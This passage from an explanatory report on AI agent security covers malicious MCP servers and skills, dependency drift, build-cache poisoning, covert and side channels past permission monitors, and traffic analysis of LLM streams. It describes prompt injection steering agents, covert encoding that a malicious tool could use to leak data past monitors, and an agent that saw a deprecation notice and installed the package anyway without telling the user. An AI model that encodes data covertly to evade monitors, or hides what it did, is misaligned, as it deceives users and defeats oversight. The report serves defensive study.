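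The larger change was automatic scanning. According to OpenClaw, ClawHub computes a fingerprint of each new skill and looks it up in VirusTotal's database. If the database has no analysis, ClawHub uploads the whole package, and a language model summarises what the code does, including whether it downloads other programs or handles sensitive data. ClawHub approves skills that the model rates benign, puts a warning on suspicious ones and blocks downloads of malicious ones. It repeats the scan daily. OpenClaw says this is "not a silver bullet" and that a clean result does not make a skill safe.

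By April 2026 ClawHub also searched for dangerous code patterns and signs of prompt injection, and had a language model compare each skill's instructions with the permissions it declared. Tencent scanned about 50,000 skills that month and reported that many of the crude samples were gone. But it found one skill that had passed all the checks. Its documentation described a tool for recovering the state of distributed systems, which gave it a plausible reason to fetch data from a server. The program then decoded that data in a way that let whoever ran the server execute any command on the user's machine.

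The harmful instructions were never in the package, so repeated scans of the same files would not have found them. The server was no longer reachable, so Tencent had to simulate it. The program's file name, `poc.py`, suggests it may have been a proof of concept, but it got through the review either way. Tencent's own scanner flagged the skill because it combined fetching, decoding and executing data, though Tencent has an obvious interest in reporting that result.

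Download counts are a poor substitute for review. Tencent reports that researchers at Silverfort found that anyone could inflate a skill's download count on ClawHub without logging in. The researchers pushed a test skill with a hidden data leak to the top of the rankings, and agents that chose their own skills preferred the ones with the most downloads.

The MCP project's own registry makes a narrower check, which is whether the publisher of a listing controls the package behind it. To pass, a container image (a program packaged with everything it needs to run) must carry a label with the server's name. OSV's *CVE-2026-45781* describes a flaw in this check. Before version 1.7.9, if the site hosting the image refused the registry's request because of too much traffic, the registry skipped the check and accepted the listing, so a publisher could list someone else's image.

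Even a working ownership check has limited value against an impostor, because an impostor can control the package it publishes, as the publisher of the fake `postmark-mcp` did on npm. After other attacks in September 2025, GitHub, which runs npm, announced changes such as two-factor login and stricter handling of access tokens. These make it harder to take over a developer's account, but Semgrep points out that they do not stop people from installing unofficial packages.

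Such packages still appear. OSV's *MAL-2026-6922* (2026) records `mcp-server-pg`, a package from July 2026 whose name suggests a tool server for the PostgreSQL database. It sent the machine's name, the username and configuration data to an outside address during installation, before any agent could call a tool.

When a package uses a known company's name, the company's documentation is a better guide than a scan of the code. Postmark tells users to avoid any package using its name that isn't listed in its official documentation. That test would have ruled out `postmark-mcp` from its first version, when a scan would have found nothing wrong.

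## A pinned tool server whose dependencies kept changing

An office that installs a genuine server and pins it to one version can still run code that nobody there has seen. James Lagermann of Corelight, a network security company, found an example in the company's lab. Zorz (2026) reports in *Your pinned MCP server may not be as pinned as you think* that an MCP server pinned to one release ran with 15 different sets of dependencies in five weeks, although nobody had changed its configuration. Of its 69 packages, 23 changed version, including the cryptography library and MCP's own development kit.

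The server ran on an administrator's workstation. In one week, the tool servers there made more than 1,600 connections to 11 management systems, including the firewall. A dependency has the same access as the server that loads it, so a malicious release of one small package could have used the administrator's credentials.

### Why the pin did not hold

Pinning a package means naming one exact version of it. The coding assistants in Corelight's lab used a launcher called uvx, which can fetch and start a Python package from a single configuration line. Every such line gave an exact release, package version or Git commit. Pinning is common advice. In *Pin your MCP server versions*, Chi tells readers to add a version number to the package name and calls that "the entire fix".

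Suppose the designer's office pins its image converter to version 2.1. That version lists the packages it needs, and one entry might read "image library, version 10 or later". The installer has to choose one exact version from this range, a step called dependency resolution, and it normally takes the newest that fits. It then does the same for the packages that the image library needs, which are transitive dependencies of the converter. The converter stays at 2.1, but a later install can bring in different versions of its dependencies if someone has published a new release of any of them.

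Developers use version ranges to get small fixes automatically. Datadog Security Labs points out that using a range also means trusting code that nobody has written yet, and that a compatible update can still be malicious.

A lock file removes the installer's choice of versions by listing every package at an exact version, often with a hash, a fingerprint computed from the package file's contents. An installer that enforces the hashes either gets the same files as before or stops with an error. One community server in Corelight's lab had such a lock file, but uvx skipped it and used the declared dependencies. Whenever uvx rebuilt the server's environment, it chose new versions of the roughly 60 underlying packages from PyPI, the main registry of Python packages.

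The assistant started one server 162 times in a week and usually reused a stored copy instead of rebuilding it. Even so, the store held 19 builds of the same release, about one for every two days.

That frequency matters because a malicious release may be available for only an hour. A workstation that rebuilds every two days at random times has about a 2% chance of rebuilding during that hour. With 100 such workstations, all using the affected package and rebuilding independently, the chance that at least one installs the malicious release is nearly 90%.

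In the earlier notation, *s* changed at least 14 times while *t* and *x* could stay the same. A permission monitor's approval in the first week therefore gave no assurance about the code that ran in the fifth week.

### A survey of 35 servers and a trial of five

Corelight also examined 35 MCP servers from two vendors' catalogues and its own lab. For 23 of them, the recommended installation would fetch dependencies from a public registry, either at every launch or at each install or image build. Fetching at launch is more serious because the dependencies can change from one launch to the next, whereas those fixed in a container image stay the same until someone builds a new image. The sample was not random, so 23 of 35 is a poor estimate of the rate among all servers. Lagermann told Zorz that every administrator he had talked to used at least one server with the problem, but he did not say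 how many he had talked to.

Corelight tested a remedy on five servers. It pinned each one to a commit, installed it once from a lock file with hashes, started the installed program directly and turned off update checks. Over two weeks the servers started 457 times, and their packages always matched the list from installation day.

The small sample of five servers hardly affects the result, because a program is unlikely to change if nobody reinstalls it. The trial mainly rules out hidden self-updates in those servers over those two weeks.

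Lagermann notified the maintainers of the 23 servers or the services that share them. One company that hosts an exchange for agents now checks submissions for the problem, and another vendor is repackaging its server.

### Frozen code and abandoned servers

Freezing a server keeps out fixes as well as attacks. If the designer's office had frozen the converter with the flawed image library, the converter would have kept the flaw even after the library's developers fixed it. With uvx, the fix could have arrived at the next rebuild, even if no one in the office knew it was needed.

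When Corelight froze one community server, 40 of its packages were already older than the versions the launcher would have fetched that day, and some of the 40 were security-sensitive. An old package is not necessarily vulnerable, but someone has to find out which of them need replacing.

Many organisations run both risks. According to Help Net Security's *Your dependencies are 278 days out of date* (2026), the monitoring company Datadog found that the median dependency was 278 days behind its latest major version, up from 215 a year earlier. Half of the organisations also used some third-party libraries within a day of release.

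Users of an abandoned server cannot choose between freezing and updating it, because no update will come. Glow Labs, the research group of the security company Glow, examined transcripts of coding sessions in which an agent had installed or suggested a deprecated MCP server, one whose maintainers advise against using it. Help Net Security's *AI coding agents are installing MCP servers that will never be patched* reports that the agent appeared to have taken the package's name from the model's training data in 98% of these sessions, and that the user had asked for the old package by name in the other 2%.

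The 98% figure describes where the bad names came from, and only in sessions that Glow selected because they contained a bad name. It does not measure how often agents choose a deprecated server.

The explanation is still plausible. Microsoft's *Why AI coding agents keep using deprecated CLIs and SDKs* (2026) describes the same pattern with other developer tools. An old tool may have ten years of tutorials and code in the training data, while its replacement has six months of documentation and a few announcements. In one of Glow's examples, the user asked for a GitHub server and the agent chose an archived Anthropic reference server over the one GitHub maintains.

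The deprecated packages that Glow counted have been downloaded from npm more than 17.3 million times since July 2025. This shows that heavy use continued after the maintainers archived the servers in May 2025, although the number of downloads is not the number of users.

Glow found four high-severity flaws in these servers. The worst is in the Puppeteer server, which lets an agent operate a web browser. Injected text can make the agent start any program on the machine instead of the browser. The developer has approved web browsing, so the permission check allows the call. The maintainers closed Glow's report as out of scope because nobody maintains the server any more.

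Ordinary security software has trouble detecting such a server. The server runs through npx, the npm equivalent of uvx, so it doesn't appear in any project's dependency file, and the four flaws have no CVE numbers for a scanner to match. Telling the agent to check a package first may not help either. In one session, the agent looked up the package, received a deprecation notice and installed it anyway without telling the user.

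npm will not simply let the owners withdraw the packages. It allows removal only if a package has one owner, fewer than 300 downloads in the past week and no public packages that depend on it. The old GitHub server had 185,239 downloads in a week and six owners.

A permission policy can help here because the agent performs the installation. The office can deny any command that installs or launches a tool server outside an approved list. Nadav Claude Cohen, a researcher at Glow, says that many agent applications already let security software inspect an action before it runs. Someone must still keep checking who maintains each server on the list.

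### What the available evidence establishes

An administrator can collect several kinds of evidence about a server's packages. These kinds of evidence are easy to confuse, partly because one product may offer all of them.

| Evidence | What it establishes | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Lock file with enforced hashes | The installed files are the ones someone recorded earlier | Whether the recorded files were safe |
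| Component list | Which packages and versions the server contains, if the list is complete | Whether any of them is flawed or malicious |
| Vulnerability scan | Whether a listed version matches a publicly known flaw | Unreported flaws and malware nobody has identified |
| Provenance attestation | Which build system made the package, and from which source repository | Whether the source code and the build did only what the developers intended |

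A lock file protects an installation only if the installer uses it. MCP Security Standard's *MCP-SUPPLY-01 — Package Integrity Verification*, a little-known draft, calls for evidence that the installer checked the hashes, and lists two commands that check them, `npm ci` and `pip install --require-hashes`. Checking only that the project contained a lock file would not have shown whether the dependencies of Corelight's server were fixed or changing.

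A component list is also called a software bill of materials, or SBOM. OWASP's *MCP04:2025* recommends making one for each MCP server and storing it with the deployment. The list is mainly useful when a package is later reported to have been malicious on a certain day, because the office can look up whether it was running that version. The list has to describe the installed packages, since a list with only the configuration line would have been identical for all 15 of Corelight's environments.

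A clean scan is little evidence that a server such as the abandoned Puppeteer one is safe, because its flaws are missing from the databases. Scans can also overstate the danger of the flaws they do find. Datadog found that only 18% of dependency vulnerabilities rated critical were still critical after it considered how the software was running.

### How a genuine build system signed malicious packages

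Provenance attestations are the most demanding of these measures, but in 2026 attackers published malicious packages with valid attestations. The campaign was called Mini Shai-Hulud, after Shai-Hulud, a worm that steals developers' credentials and uses them to publish infected versions of those developers' packages.

TanStack, a family of open-source libraries for building websites, was its best-documented victim. Many projects like it publish through GitHub Actions, a service that runs a project's build scripts on GitHub's machines. During a release build, GitHub can issue a short-lived token that identifies the project and the script. The npm registry accepts the token as permission to publish, and a signing service accepts it as proof of identity for the attestation. Developers therefore don't have to store a permanent password, which someone could steal.

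TanStack's account, reposted as traeai's *Postmortem*, describes the attack of 11 May 2026. The attacker proposed a change to the code, as anyone can with an open-source project. An automated job built the proposed code to measure its size and shared a package cache with the release job. The attacker's code altered the cache, and the attacker then withdrew the proposal.

Nearly eight hours later, a maintainer merged an unrelated change. The release job started, loaded the altered packages and ran the attacker's code, which took the token from the machine's memory. Within six minutes, the attacker had published 84 malicious versions of 42 packages. Anyone who installed one ran a program that searched their machine for cloud, GitHub and other credentials.

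The build system accurately recorded the expected repository, release script and branch in these packages' attestations, but someone else's code was running during the build. A customer who checked that a package came from TanStack's usual builder would have accepted it.

The security company StepSecurity, quoted in Infosecurity Magazine's *Mini Shai-Hulud Hits TanStack npm Packages*, said the packages had valid attestations at Build Level 3 of SLSA, a widely used framework for securing software builds. SLSA (2026) replied that the signatures were valid but the build system did not meet Level 3. Level 2 requires a hosted build service and authenticated provenance. Level 3 also requires that no build can poison another's cache or reach the platform's signing secrets.

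The SLSA project has an interest in defending its own framework, but it seems right on this point, since the attack depended on the absence of the isolation that Level 3 requires. The project also concedes that Level 3 would not make malicious source code safe, and that the framework does not cover the unsafe trigger that let a stranger's code run. Level 2 is still useful because it stops an impostor from claiming that a package came from a repository the impostor does not control. The fake `postmark-mcp` could not have carried an attestation naming Postmark's repository unless its publisher had access to Postmark's builds.

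Other evidence did point to the attack. Both release jobs failed because the malicious code broke the project's tests, yet new packages appeared on npm while the jobs were running. An alert on that combination could have warned the maintainers within minutes. TanStack had no such alert and learned of the attack from an outside researcher about half an hour after the first upload. It considers itself lucky that the tests broke, since a more careful attacker might have gone unnoticed for hours.

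SLSA suggests a stronger check, in which an independent party rebuilds the package from the same source on separate machines. If the build is reproducible, meaning that the same source always yields the same files, a poisoned original will differ from the clean copy. This takes more work than checking a signature and would not reveal malicious code in the source.

According to heise online's *After cyberattacks*, TanStack removed the unsafe trigger, switched off its shared caches and pinned the outside components of its build scripts to fixed commits. trackr.live's *A Fork PR Poisoned the pnpm Cache Your Release Workflow Trusted* reports that six weeks after the attack, GitHub closed the direct route for altering the cache. But malicious packages with valid provenance attestations appeared again in August. Socket's *OpenAPI React Query Codegen Compromised in Mini Shai-Hulud npm Supply Chain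 Attack* (2026) counts ten such versions of one code-generation package.

For a TanStack user, an older lock file would have been better protection than the attestation. A lock file from 10 May would have kept the malicious versions out, but one made on the evening of 11 May, before those versions were removed, could have recorded their hashes and caused later installs to keep using them.

### Compromised scanners and gateways

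Security software is distributed through the same channels. Infosecurity Magazine reports that Wiz, another security company, attributes the May attack with high confidence to a group called TeamPCP. Wiz links the group to earlier compromises affecting the vulnerability scanner Trivy, the code-security company Checkmarx and the password manager Bitwarden. The May campaign also affected `guardrails-ai`, a library that checks language models' inputs and outputs.

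A scanner is an attractive target because it usually runs automatically and can read everything it scans. An office that installs one therefore adds the scanner and its dependencies to its trusted computing base. The same applies to a permission monitor. Microsoft's toolkit, for instance, can run as a library inside the agent's program, where a malicious package in the same process might be able to tamper with it.

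LiteLLM, a gateway that passes requests from applications to many language models, had a malicious release in 2026, version 1.82.8. timetobuildbob's blog post *How uv.lock Hash Pinning Saved Us from the litellm Supply Chain Attack* describes a project that used LiteLLM only because another library, DSPy, required it. The project's lock file pinned LiteLLM to an earlier version, so the project never installed the malicious one. According to the post, no automatic check was in place, and the developers heard about the attack only because it made the news.

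PyPI responded by quarantining LiteLLM. kube-dojo's *Supply Chain Defense Guide* says this made every version unavailable, so builds failed even in projects that had pinned a safe one. By contrast, people could still install the malicious TanStack versions from npm while the maintainers waited for npm's staff to remove them, because npm doesn't let maintainers remove packages that others depend on. An office that stores its own copies of approved packages can keep working through a quarantine and does not have to fetch anything during an attack.

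LiteLLM also shows why a lock file needs updating. The malicious version 1.82.8 came before 1.83.7, which fixed the launch-command flaw that OX Security had reported. An office that ran the gateway and stayed on a version just before the malicious one would have avoided the malware but presumably kept the flaw.

### Updating on purpose

Separating installation from updates addresses both risks, because a restart never changes the code and a person or a scheduled job regularly checks whether to update it.

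For the image converter, the office would first check that someone still maintains the server and that npm or PyPI does not list it as deprecated. Glow advises using the service owner's own server where one exists. The administrator would then resolve the dependencies once, review the result and save it as a lock file with hashes. They would install from that file with a command that enforces it, and keep copies of the packages. They would also have the agent application start the installed program directly, as Corelight did.

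A scheduled scan then compares the installed versions with the vulnerability databases. Lagermann has the servers he maintains reviewed every night, updates any affected one the next morning and keeps a log of the changes. A small design office may not be able to manage that, but the scan needs little attention if it sends an alert only when it finds something. It should also report newly deprecated servers, which need to be replaced because they will not be updated.

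In *The PyPI Attack That Missed Me*, timetobuildbob calls upgrading a lock file "the attack window", since that is when new code gets in. The office can delay routine updates. William Woodruff argues, as summarised in the security newsletter tl;dr sec, that security companies catch most malicious packages within about a week, so waiting one to two weeks would avoid 80–90% of such attacks. Several package managers can enforce the delay automatically.

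The cases here mostly support Woodruff. Researchers detected the TanStack packages in about half an hour. In October 2026 they caught a malicious release of Tensorlake's development kit in about 11 minutes, according to Mishcon de Reya's *Shai-Hulud Burrows Into The Software Supply Chain* (2026). Tensorlake runs agents in isolated environments, but the malware ran outside them, during the kit's installation. The backdoor in `postmark-mcp` lasted about eight days before Koi exposed it, so a one-week delay would have been slightly too short and a two-week delay long enough.

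A fixed delay would be a mistake when the update repairs a flaw that attackers can already use. If the converter's image library has such a flaw, the office should install the repaired version at once and keep the other packages at their current versions. That limits the new code to one package, which someone can realistically compare with the previous version. Bishop Fox, a security company, recommends reviewing a server again before changing its pinned version.

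Docker does this on a larger scale in its catalogue of MCP servers. It pins each server to a commit and records every change of commit as a separate proposal. Two coding agents, Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, review the incoming code and flag anything risky, and a person makes the final decision. Docker treats the reviewing agents as untrusted too, because the code they read might contain a prompt injection.

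Each update's record should include the old and new lock files, the reason for the change and the approver's name. The office can also connect this record to its permission policy. If a trusted installer sends the monitor the lock file's hash, the monitor can refuse calls to a server whose packages nobody has approved. The monitor can also write the hash in the audit log, so that an investigator who later learns of a malicious package can find every permitted call that ran with it.

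## Information that leaks through permitted behaviour

Even when every tool is genuine, well written and frozen at a reviewed version, an agent's permitted calls can reveal private information to whoever observes them. Suppose the designer's agent is planning a brochure for a client. It reads the client's confidential budget, then asks a printing company for a quote. The policy lets it send the number of pages, the quantity and one of four paper grades. If the agent asks about the most expensive grade only when the budget is above $10,000, the printer can learn something about the budget even though the agent never sends it.

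The printer also learns the number of pages, but the office chose to disclose that. If the agent copied the budget into the request, a monitor could look for it there. The choice of paper is instead a side channel, a by-product of the agent's ordinary work that depends on private data.

A covert channel is one that somebody uses on purpose. A malicious budgeting tool could vary the delay before each request to let an accomplice at the printer work out the budget. The same behaviour can serve as a side channel or a covert channel. According to *Architectural Implications of Covert Channels*, a covert channel is typically a side effect of trusted software working properly, and attackers can exploit some of these channels without planting a program. Intent mainly affects how much information leaks, since a deliberate sender can pack as much as possible into each call.

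Lampson (1973) described this problem for ordinary programs in *A Note on the Confinement Problem*. A customer runs someone else's program on private data and wants to stop it from passing the data to the program's owner. The program might leave the data in a file or send a message. It might also encode information in the bill, which the owner has to receive, or in its effect on the computer's speed, which an accomplice's program could measure. Lampson estimated that a bill in a suitably restricted form could still carry "a few bits or tens of bits". Lampson added that a leak generally leaves no sign, unlike wrong results, which give the customer evidence for a complaint.

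### How CaMeL tracks data

CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues introduced in 2025, controls where data may go (information-flow control) as well as which tools an agent may call. Like the policy language Agenra, it labels data and any results computed from it, and checks the labels before a sensitive operation such as sending an email.

*The LLMbda Calculus* (Garby, Gordon and Sands, 2026) explains that CaMeL divides the work between two language models. The privileged model turns the user's request into a program of tool calls and never reads untrusted data directly. The quarantined model reads the untrusted data but can only return values, not call tools.

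Suppose the designer asks for the brochure to go to the address in the client's latest email. The privileged model writes a program that fetches the email, has the quarantined model extract the address, and sends the brochure there. If the email contains a hidden instruction to forward the inbox, the quarantined model will read it, but the program has no forwarding step and the quarantined model cannot add one. The quarantined model could still return an attacker's address, but CaMeL has labelled that address as coming from an email, so the sending policy can block it.

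CaMeL also tracks the data that a program's decisions depend on. If a program sends an email only when the budget is above $10,000, the email reveals that the budget exceeds that amount, even if its text is harmless. CaMeL treats everything inside that branch of the program as dependent on the budget and refuses to send the email to an outsider. This goes further than a monitor that checks only tool names and arguments.

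Debenedetti and colleagues acknowledge that side channels remain, because private data can still influence whether, when or how often permitted operations occur. For example, a policy may allow a program to fetch a public web page, but if the program fetches it once for every item on a private list, the website's operator can count the items. The time between two permitted calls may also show how long a private document took to process.

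### Gaps in the tracking, and a proof

Garby and colleagues describe two places where CaMeL's tracking fails. The first arises because a system that tracks only the steps a program runs can miss what the skipped steps reveal. Suppose a program starts by assuming that a secret budget is large, and corrects this only in a branch that runs if the budget is small. CaMeL raises a variable's label when the program changes the variable. If the budget is large, the program skips the change, so the variable keeps its public label even though its value now reveals the secret.

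The second gap is in the ordinary Python code that runs CaMeL's interpreter and retries failed attempts. CaMeL does not track or label this outer code. Whether the policy blocks an attempt can depend on a secret, so each attempt can reveal one bit (the answer to one yes-or-no question). Most information-flow systems tolerate a leak of about one bit per run, but a program with unlimited retries could reveal the whole secret.

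Both gaps exist only in programs with a particular structure. CaMeL's privileged model writes the program without reading the attacker's text, so an attacker would need some other way to influence the program. The gaps are therefore better evidence that CaMeL's guarantee is incomplete than that such thefts are likely.

FIDES, a similar system, has a mathematical proof, but only for one fixed agent loop. It deliberately does not track secrets through a program's decisions. It also offers an exception that lets values with few possibilities, such as yes or no, pass a check because they can carry so little information. Its designers left this exception off in their tests. Garby and colleagues find such choices defensible but hard to audit, since a reviewer cannot tell from a run whether such a value was released intentionally or leaked.

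LLMbda is a small programming language for agents that labels every value and passes the labels on at every step of execution. Its designers proved in Lean that any program in the language keeps secrets from influencing public results, including programs that a language model writes while the agent is running. The proof also covers the interpreter that calls the model. On a set of banking tasks, attacks on an agent built with LLMbda succeeded in only two of 1,296 runs. The agent completed about as many tasks as CaMeL did without its policy checks. Switching those checks on halved CaMeL's score.

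The proof for LLMbda does not cover what an observer learns from whether a run finishes. LLMbda models a run's results and their probabilities but not how long the run takes, so the guarantee seems not to cover timing either.

### Why a monitor has to be too strict

Goguen and Meseguer gave the ideal a precise form in 1982, under the name noninterference. As Clarkson and Schneider (2009), in *Hyperproperties*, restate it, one must be able to remove every command from users with a high security clearance without changing what users with a low clearance observe. For an agent, the equivalent is that changing the secret changes nothing an outsider can observe. Write O(*h*, *p*) for the outsider's observations when the secret is *h* and the public inputs are *p*. If the agent always behaves the same way on the same inputs, noninterference requires

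O(*h*, *p*) = O(*h*′, *p*) for all *h*, *h*′ and *p*.

The equation compares runs with different secrets, but a monitor can observe only the current run. In *Enforceable Security Policies*, Schneider (2000) analysed mechanisms, such as reference monitors and firewalls, that watch a program's steps and stop it before it breaks a rule. They can enforce only rules that apply to each run separately and whose violation shows after a finite number of steps. Access control meets both conditions, and so does a ban on sending messages after reading a file. To enforce that ban, the monitor has to record only whether the program has read a file.

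Noninterference does not meet the first condition, as two versions of the designer's agent show. Version A always asks about the most expensive paper, and version B asks only if the budget is above $10,000. With a budget of $12,000, both read the budget and send the same request. Version A's request reveals nothing about the budget, because A would have sent it whatever the budget was, but version B's request reveals that the budget is above $10,000. A monitor that receives only the agent's steps gets the same sequence from both versions, so it must allow both requests or block both.

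The monitor can still prevent the leak with a stricter rule, such as a ban on all outside requests once the agent has read the budget. The printer then receives nothing from either version, whatever the budget is. But the rule also blocks version A, which was harmless. Schneider makes the general point in a footnote that monitors said to stop information flow do so by enforcing a policy that rules it out but also forbids other things. CaMeL presumably loses some of its usefulness for this reason.

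A monitor's refusals may also leak information. Blocking more runs of a program can never violate an access control policy, but Clarkson and Schneider show that it can violate an information flow policy. In their example, a program may print 0, 1 or the value of a secret bit. Either output is possible whatever the secret is, so the set of possible outputs reveals nothing. Blocking every run except those that print the secret bit leaves a program that always reveals it. A monitor whose decisions depend on private data could create a new leak in a similar way.

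The example covers only which outputs are possible. If the program chose among its three options at random, a 1 would be more likely when the secret was 1, so an observer could learn something about the secret from the output. Language models generate text partly at random, which is why Garby and colleagues proved a version of noninterference that compares probabilities.

Clarkson and Schneider call a requirement on the whole set of a system's runs a hyperproperty. For some forms of noninterference, two runs are enough to show a violation. A programmer can then combine two copies of a program, give them the same public inputs and different secrets, and prove that their public outputs always match. This method only works if there is a program to analyse. CaMeL's privileged model writes one, and a checker could in principle examine it before it runs. An agent that chooses each step with a language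 model has no such program to examine.

An office could try a cruder version by running its agent on two invented budgets and comparing the outgoing requests. It would have to repeat each run several times, because the agent's choices vary even when the budget stays the same. A consistent difference would reveal a leak, but matching requests would be weak evidence about budgets the office had not tried.

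*More Enforceable Security Policies* analyses monitors that can not only stop a program but also insert or suppress actions while it continues. Such a monitor could send the request about expensive paper whether or not the agent made it, so versions A and B would look the same to the printer. The office could use the printer's answers, but the printer would spend time on quotes nobody needed.

### How much permitted calls can carry

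Since preventing every leak is so restrictive, it helps to know how large a leak can be. Suppose an agent makes *m* permitted calls and an observer can distinguish *k* forms of each. There are *k*^*m* possible sequences, so the calls can carry at most

log₂(*k*^*m*) = *m* × log₂(*k*) bits.

Twenty quote requests, each naming one of four paper grades, can therefore carry up to 20 × 2 = 40 bits, enough to identify any twelve-digit number. If the number of requests can also vary from none to twenty, the limit rises by less than half a bit. If the printer can also tell which of eight time slots the agent chose for each request, each request has 32 distinguishable forms, and twenty requests can carry up to 100 bits.

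This limit applies to one session, so an agent that runs every day can leak a little more each time. FIDES's exception for yes-or-no values is reasonable for one value, but twenty such values can carry 20 bits. A small leak can also be serious, since a single bit can reveal whether a client is about to go bankrupt.

An ordinary side channel usually carries far less information than the limit allows. Version B of the agent reveals only whether the budget is above $10,000, no matter how many identical requests it sends. To get close to 40 bits, someone would have to design a code in which every combination of paper grades stood for a different message.

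Noise lowers the figure further. Suppose each call has two forms and the observer mistakes one for the other 10% of the time. Each call then carries at most about 0.53 bits instead of one. An office can add noise by inserting random delays or making some choices at random, but delays slow the agent and random choices sometimes make it ask for the wrong thing. Noise also gives limited protection against a deliberate sender with plenty of time. Lampson pointed out that a suitable code can get information through reliably as long as the effect is not zero, although the rate may be very low.

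Batching hides individual calls inside a group. Suppose the four forms differ only in size, at one, two, three or four units, and the agent sends its twenty requests in four batches of five. If an observer can measure only the total size of each batch, there are 16 possible totals, from 5 to 20 units, so each batch carries at most four bits and the limit falls from 40 bits to 16. However, the agent has to wait until a batch is full, and it can't batch requests if it needs one answer before writing the next request. Batching also doesn't help against a recipient who can read each request in the batch.

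A fixed schedule can reduce the limit to zero. The agent sends requests of the same form at set times and fills any empty slot with a dummy, so *k* is 1 and log₂(1) is 0. The number of slots must also be independent of the secret. Lampson proposed much the same thing under the name "masking", in which the customer decides in advance what the program's bill and its effect on the system will be. The operating system might then have to slow the program down or generate unnecessary disk activity. Lampson warned that this could use a lot of resources and suggested limiting the channel's capacity as a less demanding alternative.

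A permission policy can do that by reducing both *m* and *k*. If the office allows three quote requests per brochure, each for one of the four paper grades and otherwise identical, the requests can carry at most six bits, not counting any information in their number and timing. If the policy also allows a 1,000-character free-text comment, the comment can carry thousands of bits, far more than the choice of paper grades.

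### What encrypted traffic reveals

The office chose the printer as a recipient, but it did not choose every observer, such as the internet provider or anyone who controls the Wi-Fi in a café where the designer works. These observers cannot read encrypted messages, but they can record the size and timing of the packets that carry them. Common forms of encryption add a constant amount to a message's size, so a longer message produces a longer packet.

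Language models make this worse by streaming their answers, sending each piece while still writing the rest. The pieces are tokens (words or parts of words), so packet sizes can reveal each token's length. According to *Detecting Shadow AI* (2026), an attack by Weiss and colleagues reconstructed 27% of an assistant's responses from token lengths and inferred the topic of 53%.

In *Whisper Leak*, McDonald and Bar Or (2025) tested whether an observer could recognise a sensitive topic from packet sizes and timing. The two Microsoft researchers wrote 100 versions of a question about whether money laundering is legal and sent each one 100 times to 28 models. They mixed in 11,716 unrelated questions from Quora. They then trained classifiers on the packet data and tested them on versions of the question that were not used in training.

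The classifiers' scores combine precision (the share of flagged conversations that are on the topic) and recall (the share of conversations on the topic that the classifier flags). For 17 of the 28 models, the best classifier scored above 97%. Scores were lower for Google's Gemini models (82% to 84%) and Amazon's Nova models (71% to 78%), possibly because of how these models group tokens.

McDonald and Bar Or also estimated what would happen if only one conversation in about 10,000 concerned the topic. For 17 models, they projected that an observer could find 20% of those conversations with no false alarms. This is their most alarming result but also the least certain, because their figures imply that they tested each classifier on only about 2,300 unrelated conversations. One false alarm among those would have cut the projected precision from 100% to about 4.5%. They advise interpreting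 the result conservatively.

They also tested three countermeasures on GPT-4o mini, which they chose because it was highly vulnerable and resisted the countermeasures.

| Countermeasure | Classifier's score before | Score after | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adding text of random length to each message | 97.5% | 92.9% | Slightly larger messages |
| Sending tokens in batches of five | 98.2% | 94.8% | Text appears in larger, less frequent pieces |
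| Inserting dummy packets | 98.1% | 93.3% | Two to three times as much traffic |

These reductions are larger than they look, because even a high score can come with many false alarms. One version of the model scored 93.4% in the main test without any countermeasure, but its projected precision was only 2.3% at 10% recall, or more than 40 false alarms for each correct result. McDonald and Bar Or think random padding probably makes current attacks impractical. Sending tokens in batches of five or more removed most of the risk for most of the other models they tested.

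They began notifying the companies in June 2025. OpenAI and xAI had introduced fixes by August, Mistral followed in September and Microsoft in October. Some other providers declined, and several never answered. The results for all 28 models predate the fixes, so they do not describe the current risk from those four companies.

### Recognising what an agent is doing

A chatbot's traffic is mostly text, whereas an agent also searches, waits for tools and transfers files. *Exposing LLM User Privacy via Traffic Fingerprint Analysis* (Zhang, Deng and colleagues, 2025) shows that these activities produce recognisable traffic patterns. When an agent creates an image, for instance, a short text description is followed by a pause and then a large burst of data. The paper's system, AgentPrint, distinguished five types of activity with 94.1% accuracy and identified which of 50 agents someone was using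 with 86.7% accuracy.

The choice of agents can in turn reveal a user's likely occupation. Zhang and colleagues sorted occupations into 12 groups and used AgentPrint to predict the three most likely groups for each user. The correct group was among the three for 73.9% of simulated users in occupations where language models are especially useful, and for 58.9% across all occupations, compared with 25% for random guessing. The figure for real people was 69.1%, but that test had only 49 participants and was based on their preferences among agents.

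Pouryousef, Lopez and colleagues (2026), in *A Large-Scale Benchmark and Risk Assessment of Traffic Analysis Attacks*, studied teams of two to five agents working on ten kinds of task, such as fixing software or analysing contracts. A classifier given only the encrypted traffic between the agents and their language model identified the kind of task with about 85% accuracy, compared with 10% by chance. With traffic from just one agent, its accuracy was 66.5% to 78%.

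Removing all information about packet sizes and amounts of data reduced accuracy to between 54% and 59%, so making every packet the same size would still leave a substantial leak through timing and the order of events. The experiment favoured the observer. All the agents used the same small model, the observer knew when each task began and ended, and the classifier had to choose only among kinds of task it had already learned. Accuracy dropped from 83% to 52% when the agents coordinated differently from those in the training data.

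More varied agent traffic appears to be harder to classify. In *ANT*, Li, Gao and colleagues (2026) recorded 3,114 runs by agents doing tasks such as searching the web, writing code and operating applications. The best of the 13 existing traffic analysis methods they tried sorted the runs into five broad kinds of activity with 72.7% accuracy. That is lower than the accuracy in the study of agent teams, even though that study had twice as many categories.

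They wanted to know whether a company could use traffic to check on its agents without reading employees' private data. All 13 methods were more than 90% accurate at telling malicious tasks from harmless ones, but 189 of the 209 test runs were harmless, so a method that never raised an alarm would also have reached 90%. Seven methods missed more than half of the 20 malicious runs. One of the better ones caught 17 and raised two false alarms.

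A company that monitors traffic in this way uses the same leak as an eavesdropper. *Detecting Shadow AI* warns that such analysis comes uncomfortably close to content that a governance tool should not examine. Padding or batching all its agents' traffic hides the patterns from outsiders, but it also makes them harder for the company's own security staff to read, unless the staff record the agents' activity before the traffic is padded or batched.

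## A layered design for agents on Kubernetes

Defence in depth means using several protections, so that if one fails, the others can limit the damage. *Containing the Autonomous Operator* (Podala Narasimha, 2026) applies it to agents on Kubernetes, a system for running software in containers across a group of machines called a cluster. A container keeps a packaged program apart from others on the same machine. The agents help run the cluster itself by reading logs, diagnosing faults and restarting services, so a wrong action can take a company's website offline.

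Podala Narasimha assumes that once a prompt injection succeeds, the attacker chooses all the agent's later tool calls and their arguments. Each protection must therefore work even if the model does whatever the attacker wants.

### Seven layers and where they act

A permission policy for tool calls belongs to the fifth of the seven layers. The table lists the threats that each layer is a primary protection against, according to Podala Narasimha. The kernel, which appears twice, is the core of an operating system and controls access to files, memory and the network.

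| Layer | Main measures | Where they act | Main threats |
|---|---|---|---|
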